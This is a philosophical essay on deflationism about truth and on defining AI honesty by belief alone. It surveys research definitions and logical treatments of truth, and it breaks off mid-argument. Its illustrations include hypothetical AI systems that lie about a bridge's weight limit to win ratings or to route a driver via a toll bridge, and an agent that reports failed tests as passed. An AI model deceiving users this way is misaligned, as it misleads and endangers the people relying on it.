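# Deflationary theories of truth and defining AI honesty without a theory of truth

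## Honesty, truthfulness and the proposal to leave truth out

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), honesty usually means agreement between what a system says and what it believes. Most of these systems are language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text, or agents, which are language models equipped with tools to carry out tasks. People act on what these systems tell them, often with no practical way to check it. An agent that reports a failed safety test as passed may lead its supervisor to approve something dangerous. Researchers and companies therefore want honest systems, and they need a definition of honesty exact enough to train and test for.

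Many people who work on AI honesty define it in terms of belief: an honest system asserts something only if it believes it. Part of the definition's appeal is that it doesn't mention truth. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what truth is, and a developer who requires only that a system's assertions match its beliefs seems not to need their answer. Deflationism, the view that truth has no underlying nature to discover, seems to give the developer even less reason to wait for one. But the definition relies on assertion, belief, and the content that the two can share, so it avoids the subject of truth only if these can be explained without it.

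### What a system says, what it believes and how things are

Suppose a lorry driver asks an AI system whether a certain bridge can carry a 10-tonne lorry. The bridge has a limit of 8 tonnes, so the correct answer is no. The system is honest if its answer matches its belief about the bridge, and truthful if its answer matches the facts about the bridge. It is accurate if its belief matches those facts, whether or not it gives an answer.

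| The system believes the limit is | It answers | Honest? | Truthful? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tonnes | "No, it can't" | yes | yes | yes |
| 12 tonnes | "Yes, it can" | yes | no | no |
| 8 tonnes | "Yes, it can" | no | no | yes |
| 12 tonnes | "No, it can't" | no | yes | no |

The top row is the ordinary good case. In the second row, the system makes an honest mistake. It passes on what it believes, perhaps from an outdated survey, and the driver ends up on a bridge that may not hold. In the third row, the system lies. It has the right figure but gives the wrong answer, perhaps because drivers give higher ratings to shorter routes. The driver hears the same words as in the second row and runs the same risk. In the bottom row, the system wrongly believes the bridge is strong enough, but says the lorry is too heavy because it wants to send the driver over a toll bridge. The advice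 is correct even though the system was trying to mislead the driver.

These four rows cover every case in which the question is yes-or-no and the system has a definite belief and gives a definite answer. In each row, either all three comparisons succeed or exactly two fail, so a system that is both honest and accurate must also be truthful. With other kinds of question, all three can fail. If the driver asks for the limit in tonnes, the system may believe 12 and say 20 when the actual limit is neither, and then it is dishonest, untruthful and inaccurate.

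### The two definitions and who uses them

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, put the distinction into logical notation. They wrote S for a statement and defined three properties of a system:

- Honest: ∀S (states(S) ⇒ believes(S))
- Truthful: ∀S (states(S) ⇒ is_true(S))
- Undeluded: ∀S (believes(S) ⇒ is_true(S))

The symbol ∀S means "for every statement S", and the arrow means "if the left side holds, so does the right". "Undeluded" is their term for a system whose beliefs are accurate. Writing p for what the system says, honesty requires that *if the AI states p, it believes p*, and truthfulness requires that *if the AI states p, then p*. The second paraphrase omits "is true". A footnote in *Truthful AI* gives some support for this omission, since Evans and colleagues take a minimal view of truth there, on which it is enough that "snow is white" is true if and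 only if snow is white.

A tester checks truthfulness by looking at the bridge, but can check honesty without looking at it, by finding out what the system believes about it. The formula for honesty is the only one of the three that does not contain the predicate "is true", and the proposal to leave truth out starts from that fact.

Both requirements are conditional, so a system with no beliefs that never states anything meets them trivially, as Evans and colleagues point out. "I can't comment on that bridge" breaks neither rule but doesn't help the driver, so designers also have to aim for informative answers. A system that makes many statements will get some of them wrong, so Evans and colleagues allow a "truthful" system a rare falsehood. They think complete honesty may be achievable, and they reserve the phrase "honest AI" for it. Neither property guarantees the other, but they expect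 a fully truthful system to be honest almost without exception. The bottom row of the table suggests why. A system that kept stating only truths while disbelieving them would have to be both wrong and lying on the same questions every time.

*Truthful AI* recommended holding AI systems to truthfulness, in part because a system with convenient or careless beliefs could state falsehoods and still be honest. Machine-learning researchers kept the distinction but often focused on honesty instead. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, cite *Truthful AI* for the definition of an honest model as one that asserts what it thinks is true. They use this definition to separate two reasons a model might give a false answer. The model may express a mistaken belief, which is a capability failure, or it may fail to convey the belief it has, which is a failure of honesty. A test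 that only marks answers right or wrong cannot distinguish the two.

Other groups have given the same idea different technical forms. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls it dishonesty when a system states something it "believes" to be false, and incompetence when it states a falsehood that it assesses as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty by comparing a system's statements with its beliefs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as the one that is most probable according to the system's own model of its environment. Under this definition, if the system gives a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.6 to a bridge being strong enough and 0.4 to its being too weak, the honest answer is that it is strong enough, although a driver would surely want to know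 about the 0.4 credence that it is too weak.

The most recent version comes from software engineering. In *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) define an "honesty bug" as a defect that developers can test for and repair. A system has an honesty bug when the situation calls for faithful communication and its final claim affirms some proposition p while its judgement at that moment denies p, or the other way round. For example, an agent has an honesty bug if it notes in its reasoning that one test failed and then reports that all tests passed. An agent that cites a non-existent reference it judges to be real does not have one. Nor does an agent that claims to be a villager while playing a werewolf in the party game Werewolf, because the rules permit deception. Xiao and colleagues also cover the bottom row of the bridge table, noting that a factually correct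 claim can conflict with the system's judgement. They leave out implied claims, omissions and differences in confidence to keep the definition's boundary clear.

Some researchers use "honesty" in a richer sense than this. In *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found definitions that include giving accurate information, expressing uncertainty and explaining oneself. They define an honest model as one that recognises what it knows and does not know, and expresses its knowledge faithfully.

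The belief-based definition can also shift when researchers put it into practice. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) describe an honest model as one that "says what it thinks". A model that has learned from its training data that Abraham Lincoln was the first US president is therefore candid when it says so. Because the researchers could not look inside their models to see what they knew, they approximated it by the share of correct answers over repeated attempts at a question. If that share reaches a threshold, the question counts as known; otherwise, the trained model should reply that it does not know. A system that sincerely believes in the 12-tonne limit would be honest in answering "yes" under the definition, but the procedure would require it to say "I don't know", because its answers are compared with an answer key rather than with its beliefs. Yang and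 colleagues acknowledge that the approximation depends on the model's knowledge mostly agreeing with what people generally accept as fact.

### Why designers would rather not rely on truth

One reason is that some questions have no agreed answer. Evans and colleagues give the example of how minimum wage laws affect unemployment. People hold confident and contradictory views on this without any of them making an obvious error. A tester who marks an AI system's answer as true or false has to take a side. (Evans and colleagues suggest marking down overconfident answers and allowing sufficiently tentative ones.) Testing for honesty seems easier, because the tester only needs to know what the system believes about the minimum wage and whether it said that.

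A second reason is political. If AI systems must say only what is true, somebody has to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues favour truthfulness, but they worry that a society might establish one mechanism as the arbiter of truth, and that political interests might then capture it for propaganda or censorship, or that it might stop correcting its mistakes.

This became less hypothetical in the United States in 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which polices deceptive business conduct, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy. The FTC argued that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. The proposal followed a presidential order about state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy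 Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) replied on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". The EFF objected in particular that the FTC would judge AI outputs by a standard of accuracy it had not defined. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also accused the FTC of acting as an arbiter of truth.

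On 29 September, the US government launched a chatbot of its own on the website America.gov. At first it contradicted President Donald Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Within days, as The Straits Times reported in *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it had stopped addressing certain political questions, though it still corrected some of his other claims. The change led to speculation that the administration had interfered. The episode illustrates well why people do not want a government deciding what counts as true. It is a weaker argument for belief-based honesty, because a system that declines to answer asserts nothing and so breaks neither the rule of honesty nor the rule of truthfulness.

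The remaining reason for leaving truth out is that philosophers disagree about what truth is. Correspondence theorists hold that a true statement fits the facts, and coherence theorists that it fits a suitable body of other beliefs. Deflationists think truth has no underlying nature of the kind both are looking for. Philosophers also dispute whether moral judgements or matters of taste can be true at all. An engineering standard that depended on the outcome of these disputes would be hard to use while they remain unsettled. But this doesn't obviously favour honesty over truthfulness, because Evans and colleagues define truthfulness without taking sides either. Their minimal view of truth is meant to be compatible with a range of more ambitious theories.

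These motives concern two different questions. The minimum wage and the FTC's proposal raise the question of which claims are true and who gets to decide, while the philosophers disagree about what it is for a claim to be true. Answering one question need not help with the other. A complete theory of truth would not show whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs, and an engineer can read the weight limit off a bridge without any theory of truth. A definition of honesty might therefore avoid one of these questions without avoiding the other.

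### The proposal as an argument

The reasoning behind the proposal is seldom written out in full. It can be put in five steps:

1. Honesty is a relation between a system's assertions and its beliefs.
2. That relation can be stated without saying what truth is.
3. So honesty can be defined without a theory of truth.
4. Assertion, belief and content can also be identified without a theory of truth.
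5. Honesty, defined in this way, is what we want from AI systems.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 1 is Evans and colleagues' definition of honesty, and anyone who prefers a richer sense of the word will reject it. Step 2 looks safe because their definition does not contain the word "true". Some other definitions do contain it. Zou and colleagues, for example, refer to what a model "thinks is true". A defender of step 2 has to say that the word adds nothing to the meaning there, because to think it true that the bridge is too weak is just to think that the bridge is too weak.

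Most statements of the proposal stop at step 3 and leave out steps 4 and 5. But a definition of honesty is of little use to someone who cannot apply it, and to apply it to an actual machine, they must be able to say that the machine has made an assertion, that it has a belief, and that the two are about the same thing. In the bridge example, all of this was stipulated. With a real system, the driver sees the word "yes" on a screen, and behind it are a great many numbers. Something has to make that word an assertion and make some pattern among those numbers a belief about this bridge and its limit.

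The difficulty is partly practical. *The Singapore Consensus* concedes that honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what, if anything, a model assesses to be true, and Xiao and colleagues return "inconclusive" when they lack evidence of the system's judgement. But even if such evidence were available, step 4 could still be false, because it claims that nothing in the account of assertion, belief or content will need a theory of truth. If, for instance, the best way to explain what a belief is about were to explain the conditions under which it would be true, the proposal would have moved truth from the definition of honesty into the definition of belief. Unlike the proposal's defenders, Evans and colleagues call truthfulness the less fraught concept, because a tester can apply it without first working out what it means for an AI system to believe something.

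Step 5 is about value, and much now depends on it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) build a formal safety argument around a system that predicts honestly and has no stake in what its predictions bring about. Their sense of "honest" requires more than the belief-based one. The system's probabilities must be calibrated (events to which it gives 80 per cent should happen about 80 per cent of the time), and the effects of an answer must play no part in choosing it. They say explicitly that such a system can still be mistaken, through too little data or a bad starting assumption, and that their argument does not cover harms from honest mistakes. A predictor of this kind could tell the driver that the bridge will probably hold.

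Others doubt that honesty can achieve so much, or that saying only what one believes amounts to honesty. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) reject that equation in *Honesty and Its Limits*, though they report that AI researchers commonly accept it. On their account, an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. A speaker who believes every word can still fail to give such reasons, for example by saying less than the exchange requires. They also deny that a system would share human values just because it was honest, since honesty is only one of many things people value. If they are right, a developer could accept the first four steps of the argument and build a system that never asserts what it does not believe, yet still not have what the driver at the bridge was hoping for.

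## What deflationism says about truth

Deflationists think there is no hard problem about what truth is. In their view, people already know what truth is if they accept that the proposition that the bridge is closed is true if and only if the bridge is closed, and accept the same for other propositions. (A proposition is what somebody says or believes, as distinct from the sentence they use to say it. "The bridge is closed" and "Le pont est fermé" express the same proposition.) If deflationists are right, a developer can give a complete definition of honesty without saying what truth is.

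### The theories deflationists oppose

On inflationary theories, truth has a nature that explains why true things are true. These theories include the correspondence theory, on which a belief is true when it fits the facts; the coherence theory, on which it is true when it fits with other beliefs; and the pragmatic theory, on which it is true when acting on it works well.

These theories all have well-known difficulties, which the philosopher Paul Horwich sets out in *Truth* (1998). Nobody has explained in satisfactory detail what correspondence is. There could be infinitely many stars even if no evidence could ever show it, so a truth need not be something the best evidence supports. And people who act on true beliefs sometimes get bad results. Horwich still thinks philosophers could probably find careful versions of the theories that are correct. His main complaint is that a theory of truth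 ought to explain why the proposition that snow is white is true exactly when snow is white, and he thinks none of these theories does that well. He starts from such equivalences instead, and uses them to explain whatever is right in the older theories.

### The equivalence schema

The equivalences all follow one pattern, the equivalence schema:

*The proposition that p is true if and only if p.*

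Any declarative sentence can take the place of p, provided the same one goes in both places. Some deflationists prefer a version about sentences:

*The sentence "p" is true if and only if p.*

The sentence and proposition versions can give different results when a sentence contains a word like "I". Suppose the lorry driver says "I am hungry". Someone else who applies the sentence version to the driver's words gets "'I am hungry' is true if and only if I am hungry", which makes the truth of what the driver said depend on whether that other person is hungry. The proposition version avoids this because the proposition the driver expressed is about the driver.

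The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) describes a dilemma that critics have drawn from this difference. The sentence version looks false, because "Snow is white" is true only if snow is white and the sentence means that snow is white. If English speakers had used "white" for the colour of coal, the sentence would have been false even though snow was still white. The proposition version looks trivial, since one could define the proposition that snow is white as the one that is true just when snow is white. Defenders of the sentence version reply that they have in mind sentences with their meanings already attached. Defenders of the proposition version can accept that the schema is trivial, because their deflationism lies in the further, non-trivial claim that the schema and the uses it gives the word "true" are all there is to say about truth.

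Many people accept the schema but not that further claim. The logician Alfred Tarski, who made the sentence version famous, required any adequate definition of truth to imply all its instances. But he allowed that there might be more to say about truth, so he was not a deflationist.

### Why truth is more like "game" than "mammal"

The propositions that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela and that the earth revolves around the sun are both true, so in one sense they share the property of being true. But they have no common explanation, because the political history of Venezuela explains the first and the physics of the solar system explains the second.

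Many deflationists accept that truth is a property but deny that it is a *substantive* one, with an underlying nature that all true propositions have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with mammals and games. Any two mammals are mammals for a shared reason, such as their descent from the same family of creatures, but nothing in particular explains why chess and catch are both games. These deflationists think that being true is like being a game. Horwich thinks the grammatical similarity between "is true" and "is magnetic" has misled philosophers into expecting someone to discover what truth is, as physicists discovered what magnetism is.

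Other deflationists doubt that truth is a property at all. In *Deflationism as Alethic Fictionalism via a SPIF Account of Truth-Talk*, Armour-Garb and Woodbridge consider the sentence "It is true that crabapples are edible". For this to hold, crabapples have to be edible, but no proposition has to meet any further condition. They conclude that people who call something true only talk as if they were describing it, in a kind of make-believe that lets them say things about the world.

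One objection is that deflationism sounds like G. E. Moore's view, which deflationists reject. Early in the twentieth century, Moore held that truth is a simple quality that nobody can analyse. If nothing can be said about the nature of truth, this is hard to tell apart from the deflationist claim that truth has no nature. Deflationists can answer that Moore's quality would be a basic part of the world, whereas their property, if they admit one, only groups the true propositions together. Horwich adds that Moore's view leaves truth a mystery, while the schema gives a complete account of what people grasp when they understand the word "true".

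### Why the language has the word "true"

Deflationists hold that "It is true that snow is white" comes to the same thing as "Snow is white", so the word "true" is unnecessary in that sentence. They think the word is useful in sentences that do not spell out the proposition being called true, especially generalisations.

Suppose Jones thinks that Smith is never wrong about anything. Jones then accepts that if Smith says that birds are dinosaurs, then birds are dinosaurs, and that if Smith says that the bridge is closed, then the bridge is closed, and so on without end. What Jones wants to say is this:

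*For every p, if Smith says that p, then p.*

Ordinary English has no way to say it. Words such as "everything" and "it" stand in for the names of things. They fit after "Smith says", but the place after "then" needs a whole sentence, and "if Smith says it, then it" breaks off before it has said anything. The equivalence schema gets round the obstacle as follows:

1. Start with one case: if Smith says that birds are dinosaurs, then birds are dinosaurs.
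2. The schema allows "the proposition that birds are dinosaurs is true" to replace the final "birds are dinosaurs".
3. Both halves now contain a phrase that names a proposition, so a pronoun can take its place in each: if Smith says it, then it is true.
4. "Everything" can now do its usual work: for every x, if Smith says x, then x is true.

In plainer English, the sentence is "Everything Smith says is true." It contains the word "true", but it commits Jones to claims about birds, bridges and whatever else Smith talks about.

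The word "true" is just as useful to somebody who does not know what the proposition is. In an example of Horwich's, Oscar is a good judge of food, and a listener does not catch what he says about eels. The listener can still believe that what Oscar said is true. If the listener later learns that Oscar said that eels are good, the listener can infer that the proposition that eels are good is true, and therefore that eels are good.

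Horwich uses this inference against an older form of deflationism, the redundancy theory, on which "true" adds nothing to the meaning of any sentence. The theory is plausible for "It is true that Caesar was murdered", but removing "is true" from "What Oscar said is true" leaves "What Oscar said", which is not a sentence, so nothing about eels follows from it. Frank Ramsey, who proposed the redundancy theory in the 1920s, had seen this difficulty with sentences such as "He is always right". He analysed them with the phrase "for all p", the device that ordinary English lacks.

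### Propositions, sentences or neither

Deflationists today disagree over what an instance of the schema is about. Horwich, who calls his view minimalism, takes it to be about a proposition. On his view, calling the proposition that snow is white true ascribes a property to it, but not a substantive one. His theory of truth consists of the instances of the schema, except those that lead to paradox. There are infinitely many, so nobody could write the theory out. Horwich regards the instances as basic, meaning that no deeper fact about truth explains them.

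W. V. O. Quine and Hartry Field apply "true" to sentences rather than to propositions, which Quine did not believe exist. Quine pointed out that anyone who calls the sentence "Snow is white" true thereby calls snow white. The word "true" in effect cancels the quotation marks, so the view is called disquotationalism. Quine limited his account to sentences that specify the speaker, the time and anything else on which their truth depends, which excludes sentences like "I am hungry". Field later extended the account to ambiguous and context-dependent sentences. For Field, calling a sentence true adds nothing to what the speaker already understands the sentence to say.

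Prosententialists think that an instance of the schema is about neither a proposition nor a sentence. Dorothy Grover, Joseph Camp and Nuel Belnap, who developed the view in 1975, compared "that is true" to a pronoun. A pronoun can get its reference from an earlier noun, and they think "that is true" gets its content from an earlier sentence. If Smith says that the bridge is closed and Jones replies "That is true", Jones has also said that the bridge is closed, without describing anything Smith said. Armour-Garb and Woodbridge object that prosententialists have no good explanation of why "is true" behaves like an ordinary predicate, both in grammar and in inferences such as the one about Oscar and the eels.

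The choice between these views has some bearing on honesty. Evans and colleagues' formula for an honest system uses the same S for what the system states and what it believes. If S is a proposition, a system can state in French exactly what it believes, whatever form the belief takes internally. A disquotationalist seems to have to treat a belief as a relation to a sentence, perhaps one in an internal code, an idea the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls highly controversial. The disquotationalist would then have to explain when a stated sentence matches the internal one, presumably by appealing to good translation.

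### What deflationists do not claim

The claim that truth has no nature does not mean that nothing is true, or that truth is whatever a community agrees on, though people sometimes read it that way. Suppose a bridge can carry only 8 tonnes, but everyone in the town believes, and prefers to believe, that it can carry a 10-tonne lorry, and the council has made it an offence to say otherwise. According to the schema, the proposition that the bridge can carry the lorry is true if and only if the bridge can carry the lorry. It cannot, so the proposition is not true and the whole town is wrong, regardless of agreement, preference or power. Defining truth as consensus would give truth a nature, which would make the theory inflationary.

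Horwich argues that inflationary views of truth are more likely than deflationary ones to lead to relativism. People who think of truth as an exalted metaphysical property may notice that no statement quite attains it and conclude that nothing is ever absolutely true. A deflationist requires only that snow be white for the proposition that snow is white to be true.

Deflationists do not have to deny facts either. Horwich calls it undeniable that a true proposition is true because something in the world is a certain way. Critics doubt that he can use the word "because" here. If "The proposition that snow is white is true" is equivalent to "Snow is white", then "The proposition that snow is white is true because snow is white" seems to reduce to "Snow is white because snow is white", which explains nothing. The usual reply is that equivalent claims cannot always replace each other after "because".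 Seven is prime because only 1 and 7 divide it, not because two and two make four, although neither fact could have been otherwise. This looks like a good reply, since "because" works this way whatever one thinks about truth.

Many deflationists don't count facts as a special kind of thing to which propositions correspond, but this doesn't commit them to denying that snow is white. In *Strawson and Evans on ‘Creeping Minimalism’*, Horwich allows for thin conceptions of facts and properties alongside the more demanding ones that philosophers have built on them.

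Finally, deflationism provides no method for finding out the facts. In Horwich's account of why observation reports tend to be true, people can learn to say "That's red" when something red is in front of them in good light. Biology and upbringing explain why they succeed, and the schema only allows Horwich to state the result in terms of truth. So deflationism doesn't help to settle who should judge the accuracy of AI systems.

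In writing about AI, "deflationism" can also mean the view that language models have no beliefs or other mental states, or far fewer than people suppose. A deflationist about truth can accept or reject this view.

### The generalisation problem

Philosophers dispute whether deflationists can account for truth as a norm of assertion, and for its apparent role in explaining success and meaning. Deflationists also face two more technical objections. One starts from a claim that nobody would doubt:

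*Every proposition of the form "if p then p" is true.*

We can prove any single case of this generalisation from the instances of the equivalence schema. For example, logic alone tells us that if the bridge is closed then the bridge is closed, and the matching instance of the schema then lets us call that proposition true. But a proof has a finite number of steps, so it can use only a finite number of instances, and these leave open whether some other proposition of the same form fails to be true. The instances alone therefore cannot prove the generalisation. This is a problem for people who think that the whole point of the word "true" is to express generalisations, because their theory explains how we can state this one but not how we know it.

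*The Minimalist Theory of Truth and the Generalisation Problem* (Zhang and Horsten, 2023) examines two replies that Horwich has offered. In 1998 he suggested adding a rule of inference that leads from premises about each individual proposition to a conclusion about all of them. The conclusion follows, but the rule requires infinitely many premises, which no human can get through.

His later reply asks for less. If people can establish of any F that it is G, and recognise that they can, they will conclude that every F is G. They do not have to produce all the proofs, only to see that one recipe would produce any of them. Zhang and Horsten turn this idea into a formal rule:

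*From a proof of:* ∀x (F(x) → Provable(G(x)))
*infer:* ∀x (F(x) → G(x))

The rule lets anyone who has proved that every F is provably G conclude that every F is G. "Provable" here means provable from arithmetic and the instances of the schema. In the example above, F(x) means that x has the form "if p then p", and G(x) means that x is true. Zhang and Horsten work with sentences instead of propositions because logicians have exact theories of sentences, and they use the schema only for sentences that do not contain "true". They apply the rule once to derive the law that the negation of a sentence is true exactly when the sentence is not. To derive the law for sentences beginning with "every", they apply the rule again, with "provable" now covering whatever the strengthened theory can prove. Some general truths need further applications.

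This concedes part of the objection, because Horwich had claimed that nobody needs to assume anything about truth beyond the instances of the schema, and they turn out not to be enough. But the added principle is about trusting one's own proofs and does not give truth a nature, and logicians study it for reasons unrelated to deflationism. *A Deductive Solution to the Generalisation Problem for Horwich's Minimalism about Truth* (2023) proposes an answer that needs only one example and one instance of the schema. The method resembles that of a geometer who draws one triangle, uses nothing peculiar to it, and draws a conclusion about all triangles.

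### The Liar paradox

The other objection is that some instances of the schema lead to contradictions. Let L be the proposition that L is not true. The schema then gives:

*L is true if and only if L is not true.*

If L is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then it is true. Either way there is a contradiction. This is the Liar paradox, and it troubles anyone who accepts the schema and ordinary logic, including inflationists. But it is particularly awkward for deflationists, because their account of truth consists only of the schema.

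Deflationists cannot easily give the natural response that L is neither true nor false, because they tend to explain falsity with a matching schema, on which "p" is false if and only if not-p. If "p" is neither true nor false, the truth schema gives not-p and the falsity schema gives not-not-p, which contradict each other in ordinary logic. Field therefore adopts a weaker logic, without the law that every proposition either holds or does not. Other deflationists accept that a few propositions are true along with their negations, and others regard Liar sentences as meaningless.

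Horwich rejects the idea that Liar sentences express no proposition. Somebody might believe that the proposition on a certain blackboard is not true, without realising that the only thing on the blackboard is a sentence expressing that very belief. It would be strange if this person believed nothing. Horwich prefers to keep ordinary logic and give up the problematic instances of the schema, excluding as few as possible. Zhang and Horsten point out that this does not determine which instances should go. The logician Vann McGee proved that there are uncountably many ways to keep as many instances as consistency allows, and that these ways conflict. Zhang and Horsten's own restriction, to sentences that do not contain "true", is clear and safe, but it also excludes many harmless instances, such as the one for "What Oscar said is true".

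The philosopher Anil Gupta pointed out to Horwich that any restriction weakens the explanation of what the word "true" is for. If Smith asserts a Liar sentence, "Everything Smith says is true" no longer implies every claim that Jones wanted it to cover. Horwich answers that such cases are too rare to make the word much less useful. They also don't affect most of what people want an AI system to be honest about, since claims about bridges and safety tests seldom involve the concept of truth.

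## Stating honesty and truthfulness without the word "true"

Deflationists think the main use of the word "true" is to generalise. If they are right, we can test whether a definition of honesty depends on the word by taking a rule about one statement, extending it to everything a system might say, and checking whether the general rule uses "true". The general rule for honesty does not use the word, while the one for truthfulness does, but only for grammatical reasons.

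### The logical form of the two norms

In the case of the lorry driver's bridge, the two rules are:

- Honesty: if the system asserts that the bridge can carry the lorry, then the system believes that the bridge can carry the lorry.
- Truthfulness: if the system asserts that the bridge can carry the lorry, then the bridge can carry the lorry.

Neither rule contains the word "true". Both end with "the bridge can carry the lorry", but in the honesty rule the word "that" comes before it. "That the bridge can carry the lorry" is a noun phrase. It names a proposition, so a pronoun or a variable can take its place. The honesty rule therefore generalises in two steps:

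1. Put a variable in place of both noun phrases: if the system asserts x, then the system believes x.
2. Extend this to every x: *for every x, if the system asserts x, then the system believes x.*

In plain English, the system believes everything it asserts. The rule assumes that a system can assert and believe the same thing, but it involves no claim about truth.

The same two steps fail for truthfulness. They produce "if the system asserts x, then x", or in English "if the system asserts something, then it", which is not a sentence. Jones met this obstacle when trying to say that Smith is never wrong, and the equivalence schema removes it here too:

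1. Start with the single case: if the system asserts that the bridge can carry the lorry, then the bridge can carry the lorry.
2. Use the schema to replace the final clause: if the system asserts that the bridge can carry the lorry, then the proposition that the bridge can carry the lorry is true.
3. Put a variable in place of both noun phrases: if the system asserts x, then x is true.
4. Extend this to every x: *for every x, if the system asserts x, then x is true.*

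Accuracy works in the same way as truthfulness, because it also compares something with the bridge itself.

| Property | General rule in English | Does English need "true"? |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | The system believes everything it asserts | no |
| Truthfulness | Everything the system asserts is true | yes |
| Accuracy | Everything the system believes is true | yes |

Logicians can state even truthfulness without the word "true" by writing ∀p (Asserts(p) → p), where the variable p stands in for a whole sentence rather than a name. Armour-Garb and Woodbridge (2023), in *Answering the conceptual challenge*, describe "true" as a natural-language substitute for this kind of variable. If they are right, we need the word to state truthfulness in English only because English lacks such a variable.

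The same holds for degrees of belief. Horwich suggests that people who value truth want to minimise the squared difference between their credence in a proposition and 1 if the proposition is true, or 0 if it is not. A system with a credence of 0.6 that the bridge can carry the lorry has a squared error of 0.16 if the bridge can carry it, and 0.36 if it can't. The word "true" is needed only to state the rule for every proposition, not for a single case like this one.

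Some other rules avoid "true" by changing the standard. In *Deflating inflationism?*, Wright (2022) imagines a community whose language has no word for truth, and points out that its members could still say "I endorse everything the chair said". A developer could likewise require a system to assert only what the developer endorses. This rule is grammatically as simple as the honesty rule, but if the developer wrongly thinks the limit is 12 tonnes, the system may tell the driver to cross.

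### "Believes to be true" and "believes to be false"

Zou and colleagues' definition of honesty does contain the word "true", and the definition in *The Singapore Consensus* contains "false". A defender of the proposal has to say that these words add nothing to what the system believes.

The equivalence schema does not quite justify this. By the schema, the proposition that the bridge can carry the lorry is true if and only if the bridge is strong enough, but people can believe one of two equivalent claims without believing the other. A child can believe that a box holds twelve eggs without believing that it holds 2² × 3 eggs. Similarly, a child too young to have the concept of truth might believe that a bridge is safe but have no beliefs about whether any proposition is true. For anyone who understands the word "true", Field's deflationism removes this difference, because on his view calling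 a sentence true adds nothing to it. Horwich claims only that the two sides of the schema are necessarily equivalent. But he also thinks that people understand "true" by being disposed to accept the equivalences, so they should have no trouble moving from one belief to the other.

One reason to prefer the definition without "true" is that it applies to a system that has beliefs about bridges but no concept of truth. Under the definition "asserts only what it believes to be true", everything such a system said would count as dishonest.

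"Believes to be false" can also be restated without the word "false". To believe it false that the bridge can carry the lorry is to believe that it cannot, so the rule becomes that the system never asserts anything whose negation it believes. This rule is weaker than honesty. Suppose the system has no idea what the limit is and answers "Yes, it can". It is not honest, because it has asserted something it does not believe, but it has not broken the rule, because it does not believe that the bridge cannot carry the lorry. Such a bluff would not count as an "honesty bug" in Xiao and colleagues' sense, which requires a judgement that conflicts with the claim.

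The honesty rule does not contain the word "true", even when the system's assertion does. Suppose the system has not read the council's survey but tells the driver that everything in it is true. The system is honest as long as it believes that everything in the survey is true.

### What deflationism contributes

Steps 2 and 3 of the proposal therefore hold, because developers can define honesty as a relation between assertion and belief without saying what truth is. But deflationism did not help to establish this, since a correspondence theorist can also accept "The system believes everything it asserts". Even the rewriting of "believes to be true" relies mainly on the equivalences, which Horwich calls common to all reasonable accounts of truth. Armour-Garb and Woodbridge likewise say that truth theorists of any kind accept some version of them.

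We can test this by looking for a theory of truth that would change the definition of honesty. An extreme relativist might hold that whatever a system believes is true for that system. An honest system would then always be truthful by its own standard, so honesty and truthfulness would almost always coincide, but the relativist would still define honesty in the same way. A correspondence theorist could object that nobody can explain belief without explaining truth, but that is an objection to step 4. Refuting deflationism would not change the definition of honesty.

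If deflationists are right, truthfulness is as easy to state as honesty. "Everything the system asserts is true" only combines many conditions, such as that the bridge is safe if the system says it is, and that the safety test was passed if the system says it was. Horwich says that such generalisations are "not really about truth". A developer who accepts deflationism therefore has no reason to prefer honesty to truthfulness just because philosophers disagree about what truth is.

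Rejecting deflationism does little to restore this reason, because an engineer who thinks truth is correspondence to the facts still checks the system's answer by inspecting the steel.

Moral judgements and matters of taste raise the same difficulty for honesty as for truthfulness, even though the usual doubt is about whether they can be true. A truthful system may assert that olives are delicious only if olives are delicious, and it is hard to say what would satisfy that condition. An honest system may assert it only if it believes that olives are delicious. Since this rule also uses the word "delicious", anyone puzzled about what it is for olives to be delicious should be puzzled about what it is to believe that they are.

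The honesty rule is easier to state than the truthfulness rule in one respect. If a system asserts "What I am now saying is not true", the truthfulness rule leads to the Liar paradox, while the honesty rule requires only that the system believe what it said. This advantage is unlikely to matter in ordinary use.

Deflationism does not touch the other motives for avoiding truthfulness, namely disputed questions and the fear of an official arbiter of truth.

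### Wright's argument that truth is a further norm

The philosopher Crispin Wright has argued that deflationists are not entitled to treat truthfulness as so innocent. In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), he claimed that their own account of the word "true" makes truth a norm of assertion distinct from good evidence, and that this is incompatible with deflationism. (A norm here is a standard that makes an assertion correct or open to criticism.)

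Philosophers say that someone has a warrant for an assertion when their evidence is good enough to justify making it. Wright (2010), in *Assertibilist Truth and Objective Content*, observes that people can have full warrant for saying something that is not so, and can say something without warrant that happens to be so. If a usually reliable survey mistakenly gives the bridge's limit as 12 tonnes, a system has a warrant for telling the driver to cross, but something is still wrong with its answer.

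Wright derives the difference between truth and warrant from the equivalence schema:

1. By the schema, the proposition that the bridge cannot carry the lorry is true if and only if the bridge cannot carry the lorry.
2. Negating both sides of the schema for the opposite proposition, the proposition that the bridge can carry the lorry is not true if and only if the bridge cannot carry the lorry.
3. So the proposition that the bridge cannot carry the lorry is true if and only if the proposition that it can carry the lorry is not true.

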